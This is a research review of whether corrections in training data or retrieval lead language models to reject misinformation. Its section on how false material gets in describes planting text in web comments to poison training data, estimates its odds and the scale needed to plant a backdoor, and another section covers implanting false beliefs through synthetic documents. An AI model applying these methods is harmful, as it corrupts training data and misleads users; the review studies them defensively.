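One AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did all the reading and classifying. A law student reviewed the legal examples and a few other items, but no person checked the rest. Gracia also has a commercial interest in the subject, as a co-founder of a company that develops the measurement tool and sells knowledge tools to businesses. These limitations do little to weaken the finding on the legal dataset, since anyone can download the files and look for the passages. The judgements about which errors are serious call for more caution.

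### What models answer about the corrected passages

Gracia then tested whether models give the erroneous version. Claude wrote 59 questions about serious corrections, whose answers differ between the published and corrected texts. Five models answered them closed-book: three from the French company Mistral, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B.

In 57 per cent of the 295 answers, the models gave neither version. Of the 127 answers that did give one, 57 (45 per cent) gave the erroneous version. Only one answer said that the model didn't know. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

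Guessing between the two versions would produce a figure close to 45 per cent, and the margin of error runs from 31 to 60 per cent, so the result is not good evidence that the models had learned the errors. The test also had no questions about passages that never needed correcting, so the models may be just as unreliable on EU law in general. On one question, about a safety test for plastics that touch food, all five models said that the test was optional, as in the uncorrected text. They may have remembered the original, or they may all have made the same natural guess. The results do suggest that the models had no firm knowledge of the corrections. When Gracia supplied both versions with dates and labels, the four larger models nearly always chose the right one.

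Gracia also tested for a direct effect of the training data. He compared a model trained on a legal collection that includes EurlexResources with the general model it was made from, and measured which wording of each passage each model assigned a higher probability. He had predicted that the legal model would favour the erroneous wording at least 5 percentage points more often, but it did so slightly less often, in 53.0 per cent of 1,602 pairs against 54.6 per cent for the general model. He therefore doesn't claim that the models' answers come from the datasets he measured. A single wrong word in one copy of a long law is also a very weak signal, so this null result provides little evidence about falsehoods that thousands of pages repeat.

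### How false material gets in

The errors in Gracia's datasets are left over from honest mistakes. People can also plant false claims, which lowers the ratio of corrections to repetitions even if no corrections are removed.

Graf and colleagues studied one method, posting in the comment sections of other people's websites. They worked with saved copies of pages to avoid spamming real sites. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, 3.4 per cent had comments. When the researchers replaced these comments with their own text, 71.9 per cent of the insertions survived the conversion from web page to plain text. Of those, 5.5 per cent then passed the Dolma 3 filters. The chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data is the product of the three:

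0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13 per cent

Graf and colleagues point out that this share is larger than Wikipedia's, which is 0.067 per cent of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison overstates what an attacker could do, because reaching that share would mean trying every page in the crawl. A more realistic goal is 250 documents, which earlier research found sufficient to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular phrase sets off. At these odds that would take attempts on roughly 190,000 pages, which is feasible with automated posting. But a backdoor normally faces no competing documents, because nobody else writes about the trigger phrase. There is no reason to think that 250 comments would outweigh the 100,000 or so documents in Dolma that oppose the vaccine myth. Outweighing a single fact-check of an obscure claim would be much easier.

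The researchers pretrained small models on data with planted statements that favoured one company over a competitor, such as Pfizer over Moderna. Without planted statements in its pretraining data, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the favoured company in 52.5 per cent of test comparisons. When planted statements made up one token in 10,000, the figure rose to 71.2 per cent. After fine-tuning on ordinary conversations, it fell to 54.6 per cent, 3.3 points above a model pretrained without planted statements and fine-tuned the same way.

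This experiment implanted a preference instead of correcting a falsehood, and the researchers added no documents that argued the other way. It does suggest that a small amount of consistent text can shift a pretrained model, so a small number of corrections might work too. But later training on unrelated material could also erase a correction learned from only a few documents. Both are guesses until someone runs the experiment with actual corrections.

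Propagandists also publish on their own websites. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which describes a model for European languages, cites investigations of the pro-Russian Pravda network, which published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently more to get into AI training data than to reach human readers. TildeOpen's developers removed the network's sites from their data. Blocking a known network reduces how often a false claim appears, but it cannot supply corrections that people were not free to publish. Most Russian-language web text comes from Russia, where the law suppresses content that contradicts the official account.

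## Whether corrective text seen in training leads to rejection

Pretraining on a correction does not always make a model reject the false claim. One possible reason is that a refutation almost always has to repeat the claim, and the next-token loss trains the model to predict the repeated words like any others.

### How a debunking repeats the claim

The same correction can take different forms:

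- "It is not true that the MMR vaccine causes autism."
- "Some parents believe that the MMR vaccine causes autism. Large studies have found no link."

Training on either version makes "causes autism" more probable after "the MMR vaccine". In the first version, the denial precedes the claim, so the model can learn to expect these words after an opening such as "It is not true that". In the second, the only hint before "causes autism" that the claim may be false is that it is presented as something some parents believe. The refutation comes after those words, so it can't affect how the model predicts them.

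When a request resembles neither the myth nor its correction, such as a parent's question about how soon the signs of autism appear, the model has to rely on whatever it has generalised from all its training documents. Nearly every document about the claim that the vaccine causes autism mentions the two close together, whether it supports the claim or attacks it, while the wording of the denials varies widely. A model could therefore learn the association more firmly than the denial, though only experiments can show whether this happens.

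### Documents marked as false

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false claims in a model instead of correcting them. They used synthetic document finetuning, which continues a model's training on many model-written documents, all written as if a chosen claim were true. The model was Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta had already trained to chat. The standard recipe used 40,000 documents per claim, each about 500 tokens long, and the same number of ordinary web pages.

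The claims ranged from plausible to absurd. One was that the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. A subtler one was that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The researchers classed others as egregious, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law).

In one set of runs, the researchers put a warning at the top of every document. The simplest said that someone had inserted the document into training data to make language models believe something false. Another described it as a fake document from "Makebelievistan". The longest also summarised the false story and identified the untrue parts. The warnings weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the more plausible ones. The pattern was the same when the researchers trained the model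 on conversations instead of documents and put the warning in the user's message or the reply.

When the researchers asked whether a document was trustworthy, the model easily found the warning and recognised the content as false. But training has no step for accepting or rejecting a document. It only makes the document's words more probable. That increase could be limited to text that follows a warning, which would leave the model's ordinary answers unchanged, but the loss doesn't require this.

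One training setup did keep the model from adopting the claims. In a system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation, the researchers told the model that the story was false and asked it to pretend the story was true. They then trained the model on conversations in which it did so. Once they removed the system prompt, the model no longer asserted the claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training had changed a role-playing persona but not the model's usual one. A simpler explanation may be that the system prompt already contained the story and the instruction to play along, so the replies were easy to predict and left little to learn. Putting the same instruction at the top of documents was less effective and completely blocked only the egregious claims.

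A 20-token warning makes up about 4 per cent of a 500-token document, and the rest supports the claim. Such a document is much more like a retracted paper with a banner across the first page than a fact-check, which spends most of its length arguing against the claim. The experiment also used fine-tuning, not pretraining. The model saw thousands of documents promoting the same claim close together, and none arguing against it. The result is good reason to doubt that a label alone can stop a model from learning a false claim, but it is much weaker evidence about refutations that explain what is wrong.

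The source of a correction might also affect how much a model learns from it. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, documents implanted a claim equally well whether they cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken the implanted claim on some tests, although the rewriting also made the documents more generic. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained models on texts that contradicted one another. The models learned faster from formal writing with few spelling mistakes, and favoured its claims. This preference was clearer in larger models. It seemed to arise because text with these features usually agrees with most of the data, and the researchers could create or erase such preferences by changing that relationship.

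This might give a medical review an advantage over a misspelt forum post, but it wouldn't give a retraction notice an advantage over the paper it withdraws, because both are written formally.

### Famous retractions

Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested models on 161 retracted papers that had attracted a lot of attention on social media. Journals had retracted all of them before October 2023, at least nine months before the models' training cutoffs by his estimate. He gave each model a paper's title and abstract, without web access, and asked whether the paper had been retracted. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B described 82 per cent of the papers as not retracted, compared with 84 per cent for Google's Gemma 3 27B and 88 per cent for DeepSeek R1 70B.

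The few correct answers overlapped far more than chance would predict. If each model had picked its papers independently, the expected number that all three identified would be

161 × 0.18 × 0.16 × 0.12 ≈ 0.5

The actual number was 14. The models also rarely described an unretracted paper as retracted. Thelwall ran the same test on 34,070 unretracted papers from the publisher MDPI. Given titles and abstracts, the models made 28 false claims of retraction and 48,803 correct denials.

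Thelwall concludes that the models learned some information about the retractions in training, which is probably right. But some of these papers made sensational claims, such as superconductivity at close to room temperature, and a model might identify such a paper as suspect from its abstract alone. All three models would then tend to identify the same ones. Comparison with the MDPI papers doesn't rule this out, since few of them are likely to be as startling. Equally sensational papers that remain in good standing would make a better comparison.

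The models' explanations were often wrong even when their verdicts were right. Gemma attributed the retraction of the superconductivity paper to irreproducible and fabricated data. The journal's notice instead cites an inaccurate account of the materials, measurements and data processing, along with concerns about the electrical resistance data. So the model may have learned enough to warn a user, but not enough to explain what the paper got wrong.

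The 82 to 88 per cent of papers that the models missed are harder to interpret. Thelwall reasonably assumes that the training data mentioned such prominent retractions several times, but he had no way to check. Gracia searched a research collection and found no mention of the retraction for most of the retracted papers in it. GPT-OSS-120B may also have seen little about the latest retractions in the sample, because Pęzik and colleagues put its effective cutoff at September 2023.

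The wording of the question may have caused some of the failures. Models often answered "no" on the grounds that the text they were given didn't mention a retraction, which suggests that they were checking the abstract rather than recalling anything about the paper. A question such as "What happened to this paper after publication?" might have prompted more recall. Thelwall also asked only about the papers' status, not whether their findings are true, which a model may have learned from later studies.

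### New rumours and false premises

A model that goes along with a false premise may never have seen the correction, or may have learned it and failed to use it. Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) examined both possibilities in *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* with a benchmark called ECHOMIST. It embeds 216 false claims in circulation in questions from real chatbot conversations, social media posts and GPT-4 rewrites. One question asks how far people should live from 5G towers to avoid radiation, which presupposes that the towers emit harmful radiation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated each answer from 1 (accepts the claim) to 5 (identifies and fully corrects it). Its ratings correlated closely with those of two human annotators on a sample of 70 questions.

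Guo and colleagues compared claims that first appeared before 2024 with claims from 2025, most of which were too recent to be in the models' training data. All the models accepted the 2025 claims significantly more often than the older ones, and most models accepted more than 70 per cent of them. The models rarely suggested checking the claims.

This is some of the better evidence that pretraining coverage matters. It isn't conclusive, because the older and newer sets contain different claims, and the newer ones may be harder to spot. The newer claims may also be worded differently, because those from 2025 must have come from social media. Both collections of chatbot conversations were published before that year.

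The researchers tested direct knowledge with multiple-choice questions about the false claims and matching true ones. Llama 3.1 70B answered 81.8 per cent correctly but still accepted the false premise in 57 per cent of its benchmark answers. Chen and colleagues found a similar gap with premises they had constructed, whereas the premises here were rumours that people were actually spreading. Knowledge did make some difference, since in the three models that Guo and colleagues examined, answers to false premises tended to be worse when the model was less certain about the claim (rank correlations between −0.47 and −0.55).

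Later training may improve how a model uses knowledge it already has. Tulu 3 is a variant of Llama 3.1 whose further training included questions with false premises. It outperformed Llama 3.1 by over 12 per cent at detecting and debunking the benchmark's false premises, even though its training questions came from other subject areas. Tulu's training differs from Llama's in other ways too, so the false-premise questions may not account for all of the improvement.

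But changing the prompt also helped. Guo and colleagues had GPT-4 first classify whether a question contained misinformation, and if it did, they added a warning to the model's instructions. This improved its results by 13.4 per cent without giving it any facts about the claims. So some errors that look like gaps in coverage are failures to apply what the model already learned, and a developer might reduce them without teaching it any corrections.

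### Accuracy before and after the cutoff

If corrections in the pretraining data help, models should judge claims from before their training cutoff more accurately than later ones. Saju, Bleier and colleagues (2025) found the reverse in *Facts are Harder Than Opinions*. They asked five models to label 61,514 fact-checked claims in 30 languages as true or false, with the option of giving no verdict.

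| Model | Accuracy before cutoff | Accuracy after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72.57% | 80.45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 66.05% | 79.75% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.33% | 68.55% |

The larger Llama 3.1 70B stayed at around 55 per cent. The fifth model, Mixtral, has no published cutoff.

We can't conclude from this that seeing corrections in training makes models worse, because the claims themselves change over time, including the share that are false. Li, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *A Revisit of Fake News Dataset with Augmented Fact-checking by ChatGPT*, documented this for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact. After June 2021, the cutoff of the ChatGPT version they studied, journalists rated 54.27 per cent of claims "False" and another 17.68 per cent "Pants on Fire", the site's lowest rating. Earlier verdicts were less negative, partly because the site later checked more social media posts, most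 of which turn out to be false.

Suppose that a model correctly rejects 90 per cent of false claims but accepts only 50 per cent of true ones. If 60 per cent of the claims are false, its accuracy is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74

If 80 per cent are false, the same model scores

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82

The 8-percentage-point difference is about the same as GPT-4o's improvement, but the model has learned nothing. These numbers are invented. A model that accepts claims too readily would show the opposite change.

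Saju and colleagues have some evidence that the changing mix isn't the whole explanation. In a statistical analysis of GPT-3.5 that controlled for the fact-checkers' verdict and other features, the odds of a correct answer still rose by about 10 per cent for each later year. But this shows a trend across the years rather than a change at the cutoff. The dataset also switches sources, taking claims up to 2020 from a collection called X-Fact and later ones from a feed of fact-checks that publishers had tagged for search engines. GPT-3.5's cutoff was September 2021, so its "before" claims come mostly from X-Fact and its "after" claims entirely from the feed.

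Recognisable style may also help models reject false claims. GPT-4o was right about 78.79 per cent of claims phrased as opinions but only 64.83 per cent of those stated as facts. Saju and colleagues also cite research suggesting that models rely on cues such as formality and level of detail. A model could therefore reject many recent posts because they are written like rumours, even if it had no information about the events.

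Some claims made after the cutoff are about old topics. People were still spreading old vaccine myths in 2024, for example, and a model could have learned the corrections years earlier. The companies behind closed models such as GPT-4o may also have trained them further on later material. In either case, the model would have had relevant information about some of the "after" claims.

GPT-4o also gave no verdict on 43 per cent of the claims, and the accuracy figures exclude these. If it tended not to judge the hardest recent claims, its score on the remaining ones would rise.

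Li and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT was worse at spotting false claims from after its cutoff, the opposite of Saju and colleagues' conclusion. ChatGPT gave a truthfulness score of at least 80 out of 100 to 58.28 per cent of earlier claims and 53.18 per cent of later ones, a small drop given how much harsher the journalists' verdicts had become. But this compares only the overall distributions of scores and verdicts, and a model could match the journalists' totals while getting individual claims wrong.

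Neither study isolates the effect of corrective text. A better test would give the same claims to versions of one model with different training cutoffs, which would keep the wording and the share of false claims fixed. All the claims in ECHOMIST are false, so at least their share doesn't vary, and its results favour the view that pretraining coverage helps models reject false claims.

### Controlled proportions of true and false text

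In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) continued the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 simple facts. Each text gave either the right answer or a particular wrong one, such as Paris or Marseille for the capital of France. The styles included encyclopedia entries, news reports and social media posts. The researchers varied the share of texts with the wrong answer and then tested which answer the models gave.

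| Share of texts with the wrong answer | Share of responses with the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90–100% | More than 55%, up to about 64% |

Another 25 to 35 per cent of responses typically matched neither answer. With equal numbers of true and false texts, right answers were still somewhat more common than planted ones. A model without earlier knowledge would have no obvious reason to favour either, so the original pretraining probably still influenced the responses.

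That would make early coverage a useful defence against false text that arrives later. It would also make established falsehoods harder to correct later, although Churina and colleagues didn't test this. A model's belief in a widespread myth may be easier to change than its belief that Paris is the capital of France, because pretraining data already contains arguments against the myth but very few texts naming Marseille as the capital.

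But the facts that shifted most were concrete, common ones, while specialised and time-specific facts were more stable. If earlier exposure were the main protection, the common facts should have held up best.

The shift was also sudden. When all the texts were false, preferences began to change visibly after about 1,000 of 12,000 training steps. If corrections work the same way, a small number could appear to have no effect until a few more are added.

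Churina and colleagues also tested the models in Russian after training them on English texts. Correct answers became less common in Russian too, but the models gave the planted answer less consistently than in English and gave unclear answers more often. A correction might also carry over only partly to other languages, making a model less likely to repeat the myth without teaching it to state the truth reliably. This matters because many falsehoods have a fact-check in only one language.

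Some of the wrong answers may reflect general damage to the models. The training data consisted entirely of these texts, and scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply. They fell much less in a control run without false texts. Later in training, some models defended a planted answer with fragments or endless repetition.

In Churina and colleagues' study, as in Davidson and colleagues' experiment, the true and false texts contradicted each other without referring to each other. In one example, a false text about hockey calls the puck a ball. The study therefore shows how the proportion of true statements affects a model, but doesn't test explicit refutation.

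### Experiments during pretraining itself

Continued pretraining starts with a model that already favors some claims over others. Krestnikov avoided that problem by training his models from scratch on mathematics problems. He compared random errors with consistent false rules, and he also ran an experiment on larger models, with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, to test whether the predictability of an error matters.

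In one experiment, the list of possible wrong answers for each problem stayed the same, and only the method of choosing one for the training data changed. When the model could learn the rule for choosing, its probability for the correct answer fell from 5 percentage points above the level expected from copying frequencies to 7 points below it. The correct answer was still more probable than the wrong answer the rule selected, so the model had not simply adopted the false rule.

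Popular myths are predictable in much the same way, since people repeat them in similar words. Counting documents may therefore underestimate how much corrective text is needed to outweigh a simple, memorable myth. However, this extrapolates far from algebra, and none of Krestnikov's solutions contains comments on another solution or marks it as wrong.

*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* found a link between a fact's frequency and a model's ability to recall it, which appeared early in pretraining and grew stronger. It isn't clear that models learn refutations the same way, because each repetition of a refutation also repeats the false claim.

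A direct test would be to pretrain several otherwise identical models on data that contains the same invented myth. One model would get no corrective text, and each of the others would get either plain statements of the truth, refutations that quote the myth, or copies of the myth with a warning at the top. Comparing the plain statements with the refutations would show whether repeating the claim does harm, and the copies with warnings would show whether Slocum and colleagues' result also holds in pretraining. The test could reasonably start with small models like those in which Graf and colleagues planted commercial preferences.

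## Supplying the correction through retrieval

Retrieval does not change the model's weights, so it avoids the difficulty of training on corrections that repeat the claims they refute. But the correction has to reach the prompt, and the model then has to follow it. For a chatbot with web search, this takes five steps, and the system can fail at any of them.

Suppose a parent asks whether it's safer to give a baby the measles, mumps and rubella vaccines separately. The relevant correction is a fact-check that McDonald published in August 2026, after the model's training cutoff. The success rates in this table are invented.

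| Step | How it might fail here | Success rate | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system decides to search | The question doesn't sound like news, so the model answers from its weights | 90% | 90% |
| It forms a suitable query | "Benefits of separate MMR shots" mostly matches pages that recommend them | 90% | 81% |
| The search finds the correction | The publisher blocks the search engine's crawler | 80% | 65% |
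| The correction ranks above repetitions of the claim | The model reads only the top few results, and all of them repeat the claim | 80% | 52% |
| The model follows the correction | Its weights favour the claim | 90% | 47% |

Each rate applies only to cases in which every earlier step succeeded, so the share of requests in which the whole chain works is their product:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.467

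Each step succeeds at least 80 per cent of the time, but the correction determines the answer in less than half of cases. Raising that to 95 per cent would require each step to succeed about 99 per cent of the time.

A broken chain doesn't always produce a wrong answer, because the model may reject the claim anyway. Suppose it does so 40 per cent of the time without a search, and 20 per cent of the time when the search returns only pages that repeat the claim. In this example the system doesn't search in 10 per cent of cases, and searches without getting the correction in another 38.2 per cent. The overall rejection rate is then

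0.467 + 0.100 × 0.4 + 0.382 × 0.2 ≈ 0.583

The 20 per cent figure is lower than 40, so a search that returns the wrong pages can leave the model worse off than no search.

Developers can bypass some of the steps by forcing a search for every health question, or by keeping a list of corrections and inserting the relevant one into the prompt. The last step would remain. Most experiments measure that step, since they begin with the documents already in the prompt. Audits of commercial chatbots test the whole chain, but a wrong answer doesn't show which step failed.

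### Audits of chatbots with web search

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, regularly tests chatbots on false claims in circulation. According to its *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading chatbots repeated such claims 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier. The company links the increase to web search, which the chatbots had adopted during that year.

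The chatbots' refusals also fell from 31 per cent to zero, as the news site The Decoder reported, and the chatbots debunked more claims. When they did answer, they repeated the false claim 26 per cent of the time in 2024 (18 out of 69) and 35 per cent in 2025. So the end of refusals could explain about half of the increase, assuming the chatbots would have done equally well on the questions they used to decline. Search may explain the rest, or the 2025 claims may have been harder.

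The rate was somewhat lower in January 2026, when NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) put it at just over 28 per cent for 11 chatbots. That audit used only ten claims, all about topics in the news at the time. With so few claims, I wouldn't read much into a difference of a few percentage points between audits.

Chatbots did better in a test that NewsGuard ran with the American broadcaster NPR in August 2026. The testers put 30 questions about Chinese, Iranian and Russian propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv, which Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reported that every chatbot caught this false premise. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reported that, overall, the chatbots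 debunked most of the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries that some search engines show above their results did worse.

A search engine mostly lists pages, while a chatbot can read several and point out that one is wrong. The result suggests that chatbots do some of this. But a language model also writes the AI summaries, so having a model read the search results isn't enough by itself to catch errors.

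Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organisation, tested chatbots on fake images and false claims before and after publishing its own articles about them. Several models gave misinformation both times. Publishing a correction on the open web therefore doesn't guarantee that a chatbot will find or use it.

These audits are useful for checking what users receive, but they provide little evidence about the value of retrieval. To measure that value, a tester would have to ask the same chatbot the same questions with search on and off, and save the pages each search returned.

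### Competing with repetitions of the claim

In early 2026, paid services posted many promotional articles online about a smart wristband that doesn't exist, and several AI assistants then recommended it. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulates this kind of problem and tests corrections in the simulation.

Each simulated network had six language-model agents. One, the fabricator, promoted an invented claim. In every round, the other five searched a small simulated web for the claim, read the top three results, exchanged messages, and each updated a private memory. An agent that accepted the claim also published an article supporting it, which the others could find. The researchers used 540 claims, and no page on the simulated web mentioned any of the invented things before the fabricator started.

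When asked about the claims directly, the models accepted between 0 and 9.1 per cent of them. After ten rounds, they accepted between 33.7 and 96.0 per cent, depending on the model and on which agents could message each other. The average over three network layouts was 35.1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5, 50.4 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 88.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. So a model that correctly doubts a claim from its weights alone can come to accept it through search and conversation. Removing the fabricator halfway through made almost no difference, because its articles and the agents' memories remained.

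Yu and colleagues then added corrections from the sixth round onward:

| Measure | Agents accepting the claim | Claims accepted by all five agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.4% | 81.5% |
| Refutation articles on the simulated web | 57.1% | 53.0% |
| A correction sent to every agent | 27.8% | 10.9% |

We would expect this order from the retrieval chain. A refutation article must compete with all the supporting articles for three places in the search results, whereas a message sent to every agent skips the search. One measure's corrections may also have been more forceful than the other's, so ranking might not explain the whole gap. More than a quarter of the agents accepted the claim even when the correction was delivered directly, and for them the chain failed at the last step.

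The baseline matches the result for Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller models in the experiment, and more resistant models might respond better to corrections. The agents also had no prior knowledge of the invented things, so the experiment represents a fresh rumour reasonably well, but not the MMR myth, which models have already learned a great deal about.

General precautions had little effect. A reminder to think independently and judge the evidence lowered acceptance to 79.7 per cent. Labelling the original background pages as official lowered it only to 83.4 per cent, which isn't surprising, since none of those pages mentioned the claim.

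### Telling the correction from the original

When both the error and its correction are in the prompt, the model has to determine which one applies. Gracia tested this with the same 59 serious errors in EU law as in his closed-book questions. He showed five models the published passage and the corrected one, in both orders, and asked which was correct and in force.

Without labels, the models chose the corrected version in 53.4 per cent of cases. Naming the law didn't change this figure. The four larger models mostly chose by position, answering "B" in 82 to 95 per cent of cases. A model that always answers "B" scores exactly 50 per cent when each pair appears in both orders, so the result is close to chance.

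Gracia then labelled one passage as the original text and the other as a corrigendum, and gave the date of each. The four larger models now chose the corrected version in 99 to 100 per cent of cases. Mistral 7B, the smallest model, chose it in 65 per cent.

This is an easy case, as Gracia acknowledges. A label in the prompt identifies which passage comes from a corrigendum, so the model only has to apply the rule that a corrigendum overrides the original. It has just two short passages to compare, and neither includes an argument against the other. Search results about vaccines are harder because an anti-vaccine site may also present its article as a correction, give it a recent date and cite studies.

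The models' weights probably didn't interfere much either. When a model had given the erroneous version closed-book, it still chose the correction 91 per cent of the time with labels, compared with 48 per cent without them. But many of those closed-book errors may have been guesses, and a claim absorbed from thousands of documents could be harder to override.

The easy case is realistic for official corrections, though. The EU's legal database already links laws to their corrigenda, and Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, provides data on retractions. A retrieval system could use these sources to label corrected and retracted documents automatically, probably with little extra work.

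The position of the correction matters too. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave five open models the exact evidence needed to judge claims from three datasets. The evidence raised accuracy by 1 to 20 percentage points over the models' closed-book verdicts. On HOVER, one of the datasets, no model judged more than 65 per cent of claims correctly even with the evidence.

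The researchers then placed the same evidence at different points in an unrelated text about llamas. The models generally did best when the evidence was near the beginning or end. Llama 3.1 70B correctly judged 83 per cent of climate claims with no evidence and 84 per cent with only the evidence. When the evidence came a fifth of the way into a prompt of about 16,000 tokens, accuracy fell to 54 per cent. Real search results are about the right subject, but a model that has to find one paragraph of correction in ten long pages faces a similar problem.

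### When the prompt contradicts stored knowledge

A correction is most needed when the model's weights favour the falsehood, in which case the retrieved correction in the prompt conflicts with the weights. Researchers have mostly studied the opposite conflict, where the weights favour the truth and the prompt contains a falsehood.

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *How does Misinformation Affect Large Language Model Behaviors and Preferences?*, built a benchmark from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and a set of questions that require several reasoning steps. They replaced parts of the facts with false or misleading ones and had Llama 3 70B write texts of about 500 words supporting the altered versions. They then took questions that a model could answer correctly on its own and asked them again with one of these texts in the prompt. On questions about a single fact, every model relied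 on its own correct knowledge less than 20 per cent of the time.

This result is encouraging for retrieval if a true document overrides a false belief as easily as a false document overrides a true one. However, each text in the experiment supported a single answer with no hint of a dispute, whereas a fact-check also describes the claim it rejects.

The result changed when the prompt contained two texts, one true and one false. The models then generally favoured the text that agreed with what they had learned in training, and larger models did so more strongly. This tendency is a useful safeguard when a model has learned the truth, but it could lead a model that has learned a myth to favour a page that repeats the myth over the correction beside it. The risk with myths remains a guess, because Peng and colleagues used only questions that the models had answered correctly. Their models may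 have favoured the true text partly because it was more coherent or plausible.

Peng and colleagues also tested a way to make better use of retrieved information. The model gets a description of the subject from Wikipedia, writes its own account based on it, and compares this account with the suspect text. With this method, Llama 3 8B identified 70.7 per cent of texts containing a simple factual error, up from 18.2 per cent unaided. Adding only the Wikipedia description to the prompt gave 23.2 per cent. Part of the improvement may come from the change of task, because a model choosing which of two texts is false will be right half the time by guessing. Still, the small effect of adding only the description suggests that a model given relevant facts in the prompt won't necessarily check a claim against them.

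Training after pretraining affects how much weight a model gives to different parts of the prompt. In *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation*, Han, Jang and colleagues (2025) studied instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that teaches a pretrained model to follow requests. They took questions the models had answered correctly and added false paragraphs, either in the user's message or as something the assistant had said earlier.

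Before instruction tuning, all four open models in the comparison were most likely to adopt the false answer when the paragraph came from the assistant. After tuning, all but Qwen2.5-7B were most likely to adopt it when the paragraph came from the user in a separate message. This experiment also replaced truths with falsehoods, but it suggests that a correction's position in the prompt may affect how well it works. For example, a model might repeat a myth that the user insists on, even when a search result corrects it. Han and colleagues didn't test search results, so the size of any such effect is unknown.

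They also tried warning the model to rely on its own knowledge if the document seemed to contain incorrect information. On one set of questions, the warning reduced GPT-4o's tendency to adopt the false answer by more than two-thirds, and GPT-4o mini's by at least a fifth. It had hardly any effect on the four open models. A company might add a similar instruction to protect its chatbot from bad search results, but if the chatbot's own knowledge is wrong, the instruction may lead it to ignore the correction.

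### Claims without a correction

Retrieval can't supply a correction that nobody has written yet. Researchers usually test systems on old claims and let them read pages published after those claims appeared, so it is hard to measure how much search helps before a correction is written.

Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, separated the evidence by date. For 2,513 real claims from a dataset called AVeriTeC, they tried to establish when each piece of evidence was published. They then asked Qwen3-14B to judge each claim with different evidence:

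| Evidence in the prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 75.3% |
| Only evidence dated no later than the claim | 78.2% |
| All evidence | 84.4% |

By these figures, evidence from before the claim added only about 3 percentage points to what the model could do unaided, and later evidence added another 6.3 points (before rounding). Lu and Setiawan had removed pages from fact-checking sites, so the later evidence came from other material, such as news reports. The fact-checks themselves would presumably have helped more.

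The 6.3-point gain comes partly from hindsight and partly from having any evidence at all. For 54 per cent of the claims, the researchers found no evidence they could date to before the claim, so the model had nothing to read in the second condition. Later evidence raised accuracy by 9.0 points for these claims and by 3.1 points for the others. Some of the missing evidence probably existed at the time, since the researchers excluded many pages that had no reliable date. Lu and Setiawan therefore treat 3.1 points as an upper limit on the benefit of hindsight in the strict sense. On a second dataset, QuanTemp++, later evidence made almost no difference, but only 4.1 per cent of the evidence there came from after the claim.

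The model's unaided score also includes some hindsight, because most of the claims date from before its training cutoff and it may have learned whether they proved true. When Lu and Setiawan hid the names of people, places and organisations, the share of true claims that the model recognised fell from 42.1 to 13.1 per cent. GPT-2-XL, whose training data ends before nearly all of the claims, showed no such fall. Researchers who test retrieval on old claims may therefore credit the search with knowledge that came from pretraining.

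Corrections can be premature. Lu and Setiawan mention the claim that COVID-19 was manufactured in a laboratory. Facebook treated this claim as false in April 2020 but stopped removing it in May 2021, when the hypothesis that the virus had leaked from a laboratory was attracting serious attention. This risk favours retrieval, because a correction is easier to remove from a document index than from a model's weights.

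In the meantime, a developer could give the model general advice about misinformation. The *misinformation playbook* study by Guo and colleagues used its collection of fact-checked claims to write a briefing on common persuasion strategies, such as appeals to fear and borrowed authority, with a reminder that persuasive language doesn't make a claim false. The study tested the briefing on GPT-4o-mini with 240 false claims and 40 true ones about events after the model's training cutoff. Answering as various simulated American adults, the model rated how believable each claim was from 1 to 7.

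Without a briefing, it rated true claims 0.77 points higher than false ones on average. With the full briefing, the gap grew to 2.06 points, because its ratings of true claims rose and its ratings of false claims fell. The reminder was essential for Gemini 2.5 Flash. On claims that model reported having no factual knowledge about, the gap was 0.88 points without a briefing, 0.44 with only the list of strategies, and 1.96 with both the list and the reminder. Without the reminder, the list lowered the model's ratings of true claims but not of false ones.

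The effect on people was much weaker. Among 749 American adults, the full briefing widened the average gap by a statistically insignificant 0.23 points, although it helped with claims they found unfamiliar.

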